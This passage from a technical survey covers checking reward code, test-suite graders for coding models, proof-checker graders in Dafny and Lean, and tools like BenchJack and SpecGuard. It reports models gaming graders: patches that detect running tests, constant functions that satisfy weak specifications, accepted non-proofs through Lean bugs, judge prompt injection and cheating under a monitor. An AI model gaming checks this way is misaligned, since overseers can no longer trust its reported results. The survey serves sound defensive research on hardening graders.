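Symbolic execution runs a function on symbols instead of numbers and collects the conditions for each path through the code. The energy-efficiency reward has two paths, apart from those inside `abs`. If the efficiency is negative the reward is 0, and otherwise it is v/(P + 0.01). An SMT solver can then answer questions about the collected formulas. To ask whether the reward can exceed 1, the tool asks whether any values satisfy

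0 ≤ v ≤ 3, 0 ≤ P ≤ 500 and v > P + 0.01.

The solver can return v = 3 and P = 0. These values are more helpful than an interval because the engineer can put the simulated robot in that state and see whether it is possible. For a limit of 300, the last condition becomes v > 300P + 3, which no permitted values satisfy, so the solver proves that the reward never exceeds 300. If the engineer adds the condition P ≥ 50v, the solver also proves the limit of 0.02.

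*Using SMT Solvers to Validate Models for AI Problems* (2019) lists the three possible answers of such a solver: satisfiable, unsatisfiable and unknown. An answer of unknown becomes more likely as the formulas get harder. If the tool treats torques and joint speeds as separate variables, the power is a sum of products, which is a polynomial. The widely used solver Z3 can handle polynomial constraints, and *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) relies on this. However, exponentials such as those in the tracking terms are not polynomials. The number of paths can also grow very quickly. If the tool splits every absolute value into two cases, 12 joints give 4,096 combinations of signs.

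A person can also write the proof. For the limit of 300, it takes one line:

v ≤ 3 = 300 · 0.01 ≤ 300 · (P + 0.01),

and dividing by the positive number P + 0.01 gives the result. Lean would check this proof mechanically. In Dafny, a language with built-in verification, the programmer would write the limits as conditions on the function's inputs and output, and the tool would pass the resulting formulas to a solver. Larger programs need more help. Urban and Miné report that solvers dispose of 95% of such formulas automatically for some aircraft software, while the rest require work by hand.

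For this reward, a proof in Lean adds little to the solver's answer. A proof becomes worthwhile for statements about all robots or all episodes, such as the claim that potential-based shaping never changes the best policy. But the proof applies to a mathematical formula over exact real numbers, so somebody still has to check that the Python code computes that formula. Li's definitions, for example, use an equality test for real numbers that exists in classical logic but that no computer can run.

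### Shaping terms that can only take one form

Types can also make certain mistakes impossible. Suppose a library offers only one way to create a shaping term: the engineer supplies a potential Φ that takes a state and returns a number, and the library computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The function that adds up the total accepts only task rewards and shaping terms. An engineer then can't add a bonus for progress without the matching deduction. The language must also prevent Φ from storing information between calls the way the air-time timers do.

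If an engineer used the energy-efficiency reward as the potential (and the state included the torques), a leaping robot would gain up to 300 when it stopped using its motors and lose the same amount, allowing for discounting, when it used them again. This would remove the loophole even though Φ still peaks at 300, but the term would no longer reward efficiency as a goal. If the team wants the robot to save energy, it has to declare the term a task reward, and the type then offers no protection. Python can't fully enforce any of this, since other code can usually replace a method or change an object's contents while the program runs.

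### Why real reward code resists analysis

The energy-efficiency reward function is easy to analyze, but the program around it is not. LeggedGym-Ex finds its reward functions at runtime by joining `_reward_` to a name in the configuration and looking up the method with that name. A tool that reads only the source code therefore can't determine which functions contribute to the total reward. A special rule for this naming pattern would solve the problem, but only for this framework.

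The velocity comes from a physics simulator, which the analyzer has to treat as a black box with a declared range. A range of 0 to 3 m/s is a reasonable guess about the robot, but the only limit in the software is the simulator's default of 1,000 m/s. With that limit, the reward can reach 100,000.

Learned components are even harder to check. Urban and Miné review Reluplex, a solver built to prove properties of neural networks. It needed several hours, and in one case more than two days, for small collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers. Its successor, Marabou, verified each property in the same benchmark within an hour. Today's reward models can have billions of parameters, far more than the networks in these tests.

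Floating-point arithmetic causes another kind of error, which a proof over the real numbers would not cover. Computers represent an undefined result by a special value, NaN ("not a number"), which lies in no interval. If the simulation becomes unstable and reports an infinite torque on a stationary joint, infinity times zero gives NaN, and PyTorch's clipping function returns it unchanged. The guide recommends `torch.nan_to_num` to replace NaN with 0. By default, that function also replaces infinity with the largest number the format can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

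Existing analyzers for Python machine-learning code mostly look for other faults. *Ariadne* (2018) tracks the shapes of tensors, the arrays of numbers used in such programs, and *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors in Deep Neural Network* (2021) does the same for PyTorch training code. Such tools could check that a reward function returns one number per simulated robot, a check that LeggedGym-Ex suggests doing at run time. They don't calculate how large those numbers can be.

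### Tools that are knowingly unsound

Most practical tools ignore some of the possible behavior of features like run-time lookup. *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) argues that every practical whole-program analyzer with a claim to precision and scalability is unsound, and that its builders treat soundness as an engineering choice. Yannis Smaragdakis explains in lecture slides on the same argument that published soundness proofs cover a limited language, without features such as reflection (code that inspects or changes the running program) or `eval`. The proposed word "soundy" describes an analysis that handles most of the language soundly and deliberately mishandles a few features that experts know about.

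The choice is easy to defend, because a sound tool would have to assume that a call to `eval` could do anything, and it could prove almost nothing after the first such call. But users still need to know what the tool ignores and how often that matters. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* measured this for Clousot, an analyzer for Microsoft's .NET platform, on six open-source projects. Clousot analyzed 33% of the methods soundly. In the others it made unsound assumptions, and actual runs violated these in 2 to 26% of the methods.

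An analyzer for rewards could be soundy in the same way. It could assume, for example, that only the configured functions contribute to the total and that simulator readings stay in their declared ranges, and it could insert run-time checks for both assumptions. Unchecked, these assumptions are more dangerous in a reward than in most other programs, because a learning agent returns to an unusual state that yields a high reward, while a user of ordinary software reaches such a state by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) found a similar pattern in studies of language models that train on automatically checked answers. Training depended more on whether the model could exploit a checker's error than on how often the error occurred.

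False alarms are less of a problem here than in everyday programming. A robot reward might have ten terms, and an engineer can review ten warnings in less time than a training run takes, so a tool that reports too much is better than one that reports too little.

### Rewards written by language models

Reading every term is less practical when a language model writes hundreds of reward functions, an approach that Eureka (2023) made well known. As in the section on driving rewards, the model revises its code after seeing the results of training. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behavior, Eureka ranks the rewards by a separate measure of success and modifies the best one. Its rewards outperformed human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark. The ranking tests each reward against the actual task, but only through the policies that training happens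 to produce, and it requires a trustworthy measure of success.

Later systems added checks that run before training and take less computation. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) runs each reward briefly and, if it causes an error, discards it and generates another. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) has a second language model review rewards for the game Minecraft up to three times, looking for misunderstandings of the task as well as syntax errors. This review is static in the sense that the model reads the code without running it, but it isn't guaranteed to find every error.

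Such a review can still catch errors that trial training misses. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) deliberately turned a collision penalty into a bonus by replacing `-=` with `+=`. A language-model critic found the error. A Eureka-style loop only adjusted the weights, even after being told that the code contained errors. Interval analysis would find this mistake without a language model if the designer declared that the collision term must never be positive.

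Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, examined how far trial training can be trusted. They copied a partly trained policy, briefly trained each copy on a different reward, and compared the results by a common measure of success. In their main task, a simulated robot arm works on a cabinet. At step 500 of training, repeated trials agreed on the best of three rewards at most 75% of the time. At step 1,000, trials of at least 200 updates agreed every time, but on a different reward. At step 2,000, no trial length met their criterion for a reliable comparison, so the rankings did not become steadily more reliable with training. An interval such as [0, 300] is the same at every stage of training.

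The comparisons also added 1,732 seconds for three rewards and 5,850 seconds for ten, with the best reward correctly identified only half the time. Training first on a reward for partial progress and then switching to the task reward raised the average peak score from 0.215 to 0.389. With only eight runs, this difference was not statistically significant, and giving ordinary training the extra computing time raised its score to 0.339.

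Wu and colleagues also tried adding a potential-based term at the switch, using the earlier value network as the potential Φ. A type checker would accept this term whatever the network had learned. Average success at the end of training was 0.036, compared with 0.163 for an abrupt switch. A potential-based term is guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but training may still fail to find that policy.

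Very little of the checking was static. All 321 rewards that the language model generated for three tasks parsed as valid Python, and between 79% and 97%, depending on the task, could also be executed. All further checking consisted of trial training.

Two other papers test a reward by running it on chosen inputs, without first training a model on it. *HERALD* (2026) covers rewards for language models that search for information and cite it. It runs the reward on pairs of answers, one of which breaks a rule, and checks whether the rule-breaking answer scores higher. Only 18 of its 58,368 training examples triggered the added check, so the paper gives little evidence about how the check affects training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, an automated search for inputs that the code wrongly rewards.

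A paired test of walking against coasting would expose the fault in the energy-efficiency reward, but only if someone thinks to test coasting. Purely random testing would take a while. If a program draws speeds uniformly from 0 to 3 m/s and powers uniformly from 0 to 500 watts, only about one draw in 75,000 gives a reward above 100. Fuzzers often try extreme values such as 0 first, and one that did would find the fault at once. Interval analysis finds it in a single pass.

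No one appears to have published a static analyzer built for reward code, although companies may have internal tools. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) uses abstract interpretation to compute a lower bound on the reward a policy will earn in a model of its environment. It analyzes the policy and takes the reward function as given. One of its theorems assumes that the reward for a single step has known bounds, and interval analysis of the reward code could supply them.

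The closest existing tool is in *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), where language models write short control programs in Python. A translator turns each program's arithmetic and conditionals into formulas for the Z3 solver, with a declared range for each of ten inputs. Z3 then either proves a safety rule for all valid inputs or returns a counterexample. The translator supports only part of Python, and the proofs apply only to runs that finish normally. The energy-efficiency reward would fit within these limits if an engineer rewrote it for a single robot, with speed and power as inputs.

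## Test suites as rewards for coding models

A tool can analyze the energy-efficiency reward before training because the whole formula already exists. The reward for a coding model, however, usually depends on running a program the model has just written.

Many training tasks for coding models come from the history of real software. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which develops language models, builds such tasks. Each one starts from a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project) that resolved a reported issue. Software separates the fix from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its state before the fix. The model receives the issue and the unfixed project and edits the code. A script then runs the tests, and the pass or fail result is the reward. Before using a script, the team checks that it fails on the unfixed project and passes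 on the fixed one.

Benchmarks score finished models in the same way. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a patch (a set of edits to the code) has to pass the tests that show whether it solves the issue, as well as others that would reveal damage elsewhere in the project. In outline, the reward is:

```python
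def R(patch):
    project = apply(patch, unfixed_project)
    return 1 if run_tests(project) else 0
```

In the first section, a reward function ran an arbitrary program P. When the reward is a test suite, the agent supplies a new P with every answer. A time limit can ensure that the grader stops, but the tests check P only on the inputs they contain.

Nearly any ordinary test suite can reward a program that doesn't do the task. A program that stores the expected answer for each tested input passes every test, even if it is wrong on all other inputs. It is harder to determine whether a model will submit such a program, and whether its code can interfere with the grader.

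### Submissions that interfere with the grader

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system that directs an AI coding agent to work out how a benchmark computes its scores, search for flaws, and write an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving any of the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them.

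The flaws fall into eight classes:

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment or even a process |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The grader executes data that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's output sways a language model that acts as judge |
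| Weak string matching | Frequent keywords are enough to score |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | Something easier than the task earns full marks |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights it doesn't need, such as unrestricted internet access |

SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same environment as the submitted patch and scores the patch on the results reported there. A patch could include a small file that changed the reported results, so that almost every task counted as solved. More tests would not have helped, because the file would have changed their results too.

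BenchJack includes static rules that search a grader's code for patterns such as calls to `eval`. These rules speed up the search for flaws, but Wang and colleagues say they miss many, especially logic errors such as prompt injection and gaps in evaluation. To find those, BenchJack relies on the coding agent to read the code, and the agent may miss some too.

One round of patches stopped the original exploits on almost every benchmark. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, its success rate fell by more than half on only four. Those four had sounder designs to begin with, including strong isolation between agent and grader. After three rounds of patching and renewed attack, fewer than 10% of the tasks in those four benchmarks were still open to exploits. Wang and colleagues think the riskier designs, such as those that run the agent and the grader in one process, need rebuilding.

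*Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a grader that keeps the agent's code separate from the scoring. It rebuilds the program from the agent's source files and runs it under a user account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the reward. It ends the agent's processes before computing the reward, and gives zero if the build fails or fewer tests run than expected.

If the operating system enforces these permissions, they apply to every program the agent could submit, so nobody has to analyze the submission. Like clipping a reward to between −1 and 1, they limit what unknown code can do to the score, but they don't show that the code did the task. Language-theoretic security, which a later section discusses, would also simplify the input, but a coding task limits how far this can go because the answer has to be a program.

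### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Isolation doesn't help when the tests are too weak. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often that happens. The gold patch is a task's reference fix. Rajan calls a task hackable if some other patch passes its tests but behaves differently from the gold patch. (Skalse and colleagues used the same word for a pair of reward functions.)

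For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a language model wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. It was given the issue, the tests that had to start passing and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. For patches that passed, another model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with the gold patch's.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case the issue describes |
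|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on a case the issue doesn't cover may be a legitimate alternative. The 49 tasks come from two Python projects, so the percentages may not hold for the whole benchmark.

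Some of the patches cheat blatantly; one applied its fix only when it detected that particular tests were running. But an attacker told to cheat may still write a correct patch. When the stronger attacker couldn't see the gold patch, 31% of its passing patches matched it anyway. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one.

Rajan also examined the training data for an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, whose developers had kept each example because its patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the gold patch, 19.4% gave a different answer on a case that the issue describes. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. No person checked these verdicts. The figure rises to 10.5% if it includes every patch judged wrong in either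 of two model reviews.

Test suites can still be exploited after careful maintenance. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits for 23.

### What a failed attack shows

The first two attackers in the table faced the same tests, so the rise from 22.4% to 57.8% came entirely from the change of attacker. Rajan concludes that such a rate depends on both the tests and the attacker, and that auditors should name the attacker when they report it.

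Published estimates of how many of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, are hackable vary even more. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 13, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts 47. Both papers report 3,632 successful attacks by the same three models, so their counts presumably differ because they assign attacks to tasks differently. BenchJack's exploit worked on nearly all 89 tasks of what appears to be the same version of the benchmark.

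A successful attack proves that a task has a fault, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it has none, so an audit by attack can give only a lower limit on the number of faulty tasks. In one of Rajan's experiments, an AI agent had up to an hour per task to trick the graders of 61 scientific tasks, and it failed every time. Rajan then took correct outputs, corrupted them in known ways and submitted them to 40 of the graders. Five accepted clearly wrong output, including one that gave full reward when the required locations were all NaN. Four of these five were among the graders the agent had failed to trick.

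A sound analysis errs in the other direction, toward false alarms. A sound tool for graders could declare a task safe only if no program whatsoever could pass the tests without doing the task. Since a table of stored answers passes almost any test suite, the tool would have to flag nearly every task. An auditor would then know that the share of hackable tasks lies somewhere between 57.8% and about 100%, which doesn't help much in choosing which tasks to repair. (SpecGuard, which the next section covers, proves that a task is broken before any agent attempts it.)

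### Repairing the graders

Tests added to block exploits may also be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write such tests, 65 of the 105 that ran to a clear result (61.9%) failed on the gold patch, so they would have rejected the correct fix. In a run without the gold-patch check, a second model judged that the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

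Zhong and colleagues use three language models in a loop. A hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader to block whatever worked, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The software keeps the change only if the solver still passes, and then the hacker attacks again. The hacker can read the grader's code, which is meant to make up for the hacker being weaker than future attackers.

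The solver turned out to be essential. On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, the researchers replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save computation. The success rate of attacks based on published exploits fell from 62% to 0%, but the final grader also rejected every honest solution in the evaluation, because the fixer had blocked a standard way of submitting code that the reference solution did not use. After two of the defenses were relaxed, the grader accepted the honest solutions again and the attacks still failed. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, with a language model as the solver, the success rate of a stronger model's attacks fell from 39% to 17%, while honest success fell from 76% to 65%.

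Zeng and colleagues first move the grader into a separate environment that receives only specified output files. They then run a similar loop and also check each change against a collection of known correct solutions. In the table, Claude Opus 5 attacks 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that a weaker model has hardened. The figures are percentages of attempts.

| | Original grader | After separation | After 15 rounds |
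|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without the grader's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Successful attacks with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Successful honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation accounts for most of the fall in attacks from 69.9% to 12.1%, but it barely reduces attacks by someone who can read the grader's code. A model in training usually can't read the code, but it receives thousands of rewards from similar graders, so it presumably knows more than an attacker without the code and less than one with it. When Zeng and colleagues removed the checks that protect honest solutions, attacks by attackers with the code fell further, to 57.5%, but the success rate of honest solutions dropped to 71.2%.

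Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the grader. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Zhong and colleagues point out that, inside the test environment, this leaves the same visible result as ordinary deletion, so the grader has no evidence to distinguish the two.

### Tests that reject correct work

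Tests can also be so strict that they reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark, which found this flaw in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the auditors chose tasks that models often failed, but it must be at least 0.276 × 0.594, or about 16%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

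The Qwen Team found similar faults in its training tasks. Some tests checked a function unrelated to the issue or expected a spelling mistake in the output, and some issues referred to private discussions that the model couldn't read. Such faults were much more common in tasks the team's model never solved than in tasks it solved often. A team that keeps only tasks its model usually fails may therefore collect bad tests. Training on tasks that passed a quality filter improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

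### Whether leaky tests harm the model

A wrong patch that earns a reward does little damage if the model learns nothing from it. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model for 400 steps on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy earned rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 generated tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and criterion before collecting the data, and repeated the training with five random seeds. On new tasks, the copy trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.75 points.

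The weak tests had still rewarded many wrong answers. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the stronger tests and found that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as defects in the stronger tests.

The learning algorithm helps explain why this did so little harm. It compares eight answers to the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If three answers are right, one is wrong but passes, and four fail, the four passing answers get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one over the right ones. Training reinforces only wrong programs when every passing answer in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing answer. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they did not become a larger share of the rewarded answers during training.

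Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce wrong rewards, using an audit that Zhang calls static although it runs the programs. Before training, the model wrote 16 answers to each task, and Zhang counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. The resulting ranking of tasks correlated at 0.80 with the share of wrong rewards during training.

The experiment covers small models, short tasks and ordinary mistakes. A search of the wrong programs found no sign that any was written to exploit the tests. Results may differ for models that do learn to exploit graders. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Zhang and Rajan both cite, found that reward hacking learned in real coding environments can generalize to broader misalignment, meaning unwanted behavior outside those tasks. That finding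 is compatible with the experiment's result because Zhang's models never learned to cheat.

The Qwen Team saw a model learn to cheat. It compared training on tests alone with training that also used a monitor, which looked for behavior such as searching online for the original fix and reduced the reward for it. Without the monitor, 40.2% of attempts on three benchmarks passed cleanly and another 28.6% passed with suspicious behavior. With it, the figures were 60.5% and 0.6%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone looking only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. However, the same monitor both penalized and counted suspicious behavior, so part of the improvement could be cheating that it no longer detected.

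*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep changing their graders. It argues that a grader should be practical to run at the scale of training, faithful to what people want, and hard to exploit, and that existing graders mostly meet only two of these requirements. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what users want. Language-model judges are also practical and are more faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool, but there are too few of them. When the team trained a model to build web pages, judges that looked only at code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the model's answers grew longer. A judge that scored pages by operating them in a browser avoided this problem.

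The paper also cites Rice's theorem to support updating graders, but the theorem doesn't rule out a reliable grader for a particular task, and it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The evidence from attacks and training runs is a better argument. But after each update, the results of an auditor's last audit may no longer apply, and the more faithful graders in the paper rely on judgments that are harder to check mechanically than a test.

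## Proof checkers as graders, and proofs that a task is broken

A grader can require the model to submit a proof that its program meets a specification, and give the reward only if a proof checker accepts the proof. Unlike a test suite, the proof covers every input, so a program that looks up stored answers to the tests no longer earns a reward.

The grader never has to decide an undecidable question, because the model supplies the proof. In the proof assistant Lean, a small component called the kernel checks every step of a finished proof, and a model that can't find a proof gets no reward.

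In the verification language Dafny, the model writes the program and some hints, such as facts that stay true throughout a loop, and an SMT solver searches for the rest of the proof. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) notes that the solver sometimes fails to confirm a correct claim but should never accept a wrong one. The undecidable cases therefore leave some correct programs without a reward.

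A team that uses such a grader has to trust the specification, the checker and the software around the checker, all of which have had faults.

### Specifications that a constant function meets

Suppose a team wants a function that returns the absolute value of a whole number, but specifies only, in the line that starts with `ensures`, that the result must not be negative:

```dafny
method Abs(n: int) returns (result: int)
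  ensures result >= 0
{ result := 0; }
```

Dafny substitutes 0 for the result and gets 0 ≥ 0, which is true for every n, so it accepts the program even though the program is useless. Adding the line `ensures result == n || result == -n` gives the condition "0 = n or 0 = −n", which is false for n = 5, so Dafny rejects the constant function. Together, the two lines allow only the absolute value.

Models learn to exploit such gaps. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny tasks. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if the model had changed the specification or told Dafny to skip the proof. The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then slipped to 0.539 by the end of training, when the reward on the training tasks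 had reached 0.752.

That gap looks like ordinary overfitting. The more serious problem is that both figures include successes that came from exploiting a poor specification. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only a non-negative result, and the model returned 0. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan examined only the five held-out tasks that the software logged at each checkpoint, so the share of the reward that came from such shortcuts is unknown.

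Tan then used a language model to filter a larger collection of tasks, keeping 1,149 of 2,334. On these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. Tan takes the lower scores as a sign that the reward now measures real skill more closely. That is plausible, but the filter also removed the easiest tasks, which would have lowered the scores anyway.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

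Weak specifications are a bigger problem when the model writes the specification. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecRL* that any program meets the condition `ensures true`. Yan and colleagues trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. When the reward depended only on compiling and passing the verifier, the models passed more often but left out conditions that were hard to prove.

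Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification. Such a specification must allow every input the reference allows, and its guarantees for those inputs must imply the reference's guarantees. Dafny can check both conditions. The added reward stopped the decline in quality, but a slightly smaller share of specifications passed.

This reward is all or nothing, and a reference can be weak. Huang and colleagues run the program, change its outputs to wrong ones, and score a specification by the fraction of these wrong outputs it rejects. Take a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and 99 for the empty list. A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only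 the 3, so it scores 1/4. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it scores 3/4. A vacuous specification gets zero reward, and so does any submission with an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof.

After this training, the specifications of a 7-billion-parameter model rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs on a benchmark of longer programs, up from 18.2%. However, the method treats whatever the program does as correct, so if the program had a bug, the highest-scoring specification would describe the buggy behavior.

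When the task supplies the specification, a grader can check whether the model has tampered with it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for each part of the proof that succeeds, but an audit can overrule the verifier. A complete proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. Proving an altered specification scores between −1 and 0. Assuming what the model should have proved scores −2 or less, which is worse than submitting nothing (−1.5).

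With this reward, the share of held-out DafnyBench programs that the model could write and prove rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward. On tasks based on real Python projects, it rose from 56.3% to 100%. But when the agent also had to patch the actual project, only 72.5% of its patches passed the project's tests. The proofs concern a separate model of the project's code, so they don't guarantee that the patch works.

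### Non-proofs that got past Lean

The best-documented case of a model getting an invalid proof accepted involves `apply?`, a Lean command that searches for a theorem to finish a step. If the search fails, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder and should print a warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that could suppress the warning. Lean then reported success even though the theorem had never passed the kernel's ordinary check.

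At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, two of them by its 7-billion-parameter version. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that this version solved 13 problems that the 671-billion-parameter version could not, and presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

Lean's developers fixed the bug. A grader can also detect the placeholder by having Lean list the axioms behind a theorem, where it appears as an extra axiom. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) used this list to catch another such proof in an older version of Lean, 4.9.0.

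Another route uses Lean's option to run a calculation as compiled code and accept the result as an axiom, which is faster than doing the calculation in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. This mismatch "proves" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Here too, the use of compiled code shows up in the proof's list of axioms, so a grader can reject such proofs.

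In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in its kernel. Lean lets a submission run arbitrary code while it builds a proof, and either bug could let that code make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. For untrusted proofs, the developers recommend comparator, which builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof, and checks outside the sandbox that it proves exactly the statement in a trusted file. Comparator protected users against the first bug, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), but not against the second, according to its *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

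An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have the second bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* now recommends checking possibly malicious proofs with several kernels. All of these faults involved general-purpose features around the kernel of an otherwise very restricted checker: a search command, a compiler, or code that runs during the build.

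A training team might not notice if its model found the next such bug. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) suggested mixing false theorems into the training set, so that any accepted "proof" of one would reveal a fault. In the same discussion, Jason Rute replied that a model may not try to prove a blatantly false statement. GasStationManager also worried that discarding every model caught this way might leave only models that avoid the traps.

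### Proofs that a task is broken

A working kernel can't check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing by zero, so a literal translation of a textbook problem can change its meaning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran static checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants, and got 4,833 findings. Most were warnings, but in 398 cases a defect was mechanically confirmed, for example by a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction among its assumptions.

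Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, apply the same idea to coding tasks. They call a task conflicted if no program can both do what the description asks and pass the tests. SpecGuard trusts the description and tries to prove

¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)),

which means that no program f satisfies both the formalized description and the formalized tests. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended behavior. This keeps a wrong test from influencing the specification. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third writes a connector, which feeds each test's inputs to the function and compares the result with what the test demands.

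In one task, Django, a Python web framework, should print years with four digits. The researchers changed a test so that it required "001" for the year 1. The first agent's specification is a function that pads the year with zeros to four digits, so it returns "0001". Lean computes this value and proves that it differs from "001", so any program that matches the function must fail the test. Whether some program meets two arbitrary specifications is undecidable in general, but this specification gives a single output for each input, so Lean only has to calculate.

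The main experiment used 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests the researchers had changed to contradict the task descriptions. The table compares SpecGuard with a judge that takes a majority vote of five model verdicts. Both use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflicts certified by a Lean proof | 51.1% | none |
| Conflicts passed as fine | 8.1% | 39.8% |
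| Conflicted tasks left inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Original tasks wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard detects slightly fewer conflicts than the judge, but it also passes far fewer conflicted tasks as sound. This is because it returns "inconclusive" when it can't connect the description to the tests, whereas the judge always gave a verdict. If a team also held back the inconclusive tasks, it would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard detected 72.8% of conflicts, the highest rate of the four models tested, and certified 49.6%.

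False positives matter more when conflicts are rare. If 10 in 100 tasks are conflicted, these rates imply that SpecGuard would correctly flag about 5.7 tasks and wrongly flag about 5.4. The judge would correctly flag 6.0 and wrongly flag 2.1, but its verdicts come with no proof to check.

The researchers also collected 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects. SpecGuard flagged nine of them and produced a certificate for eight of those nine. It passed one as fine and was inconclusive on the other twelve. This test cannot measure false positives because every case was a real conflict.

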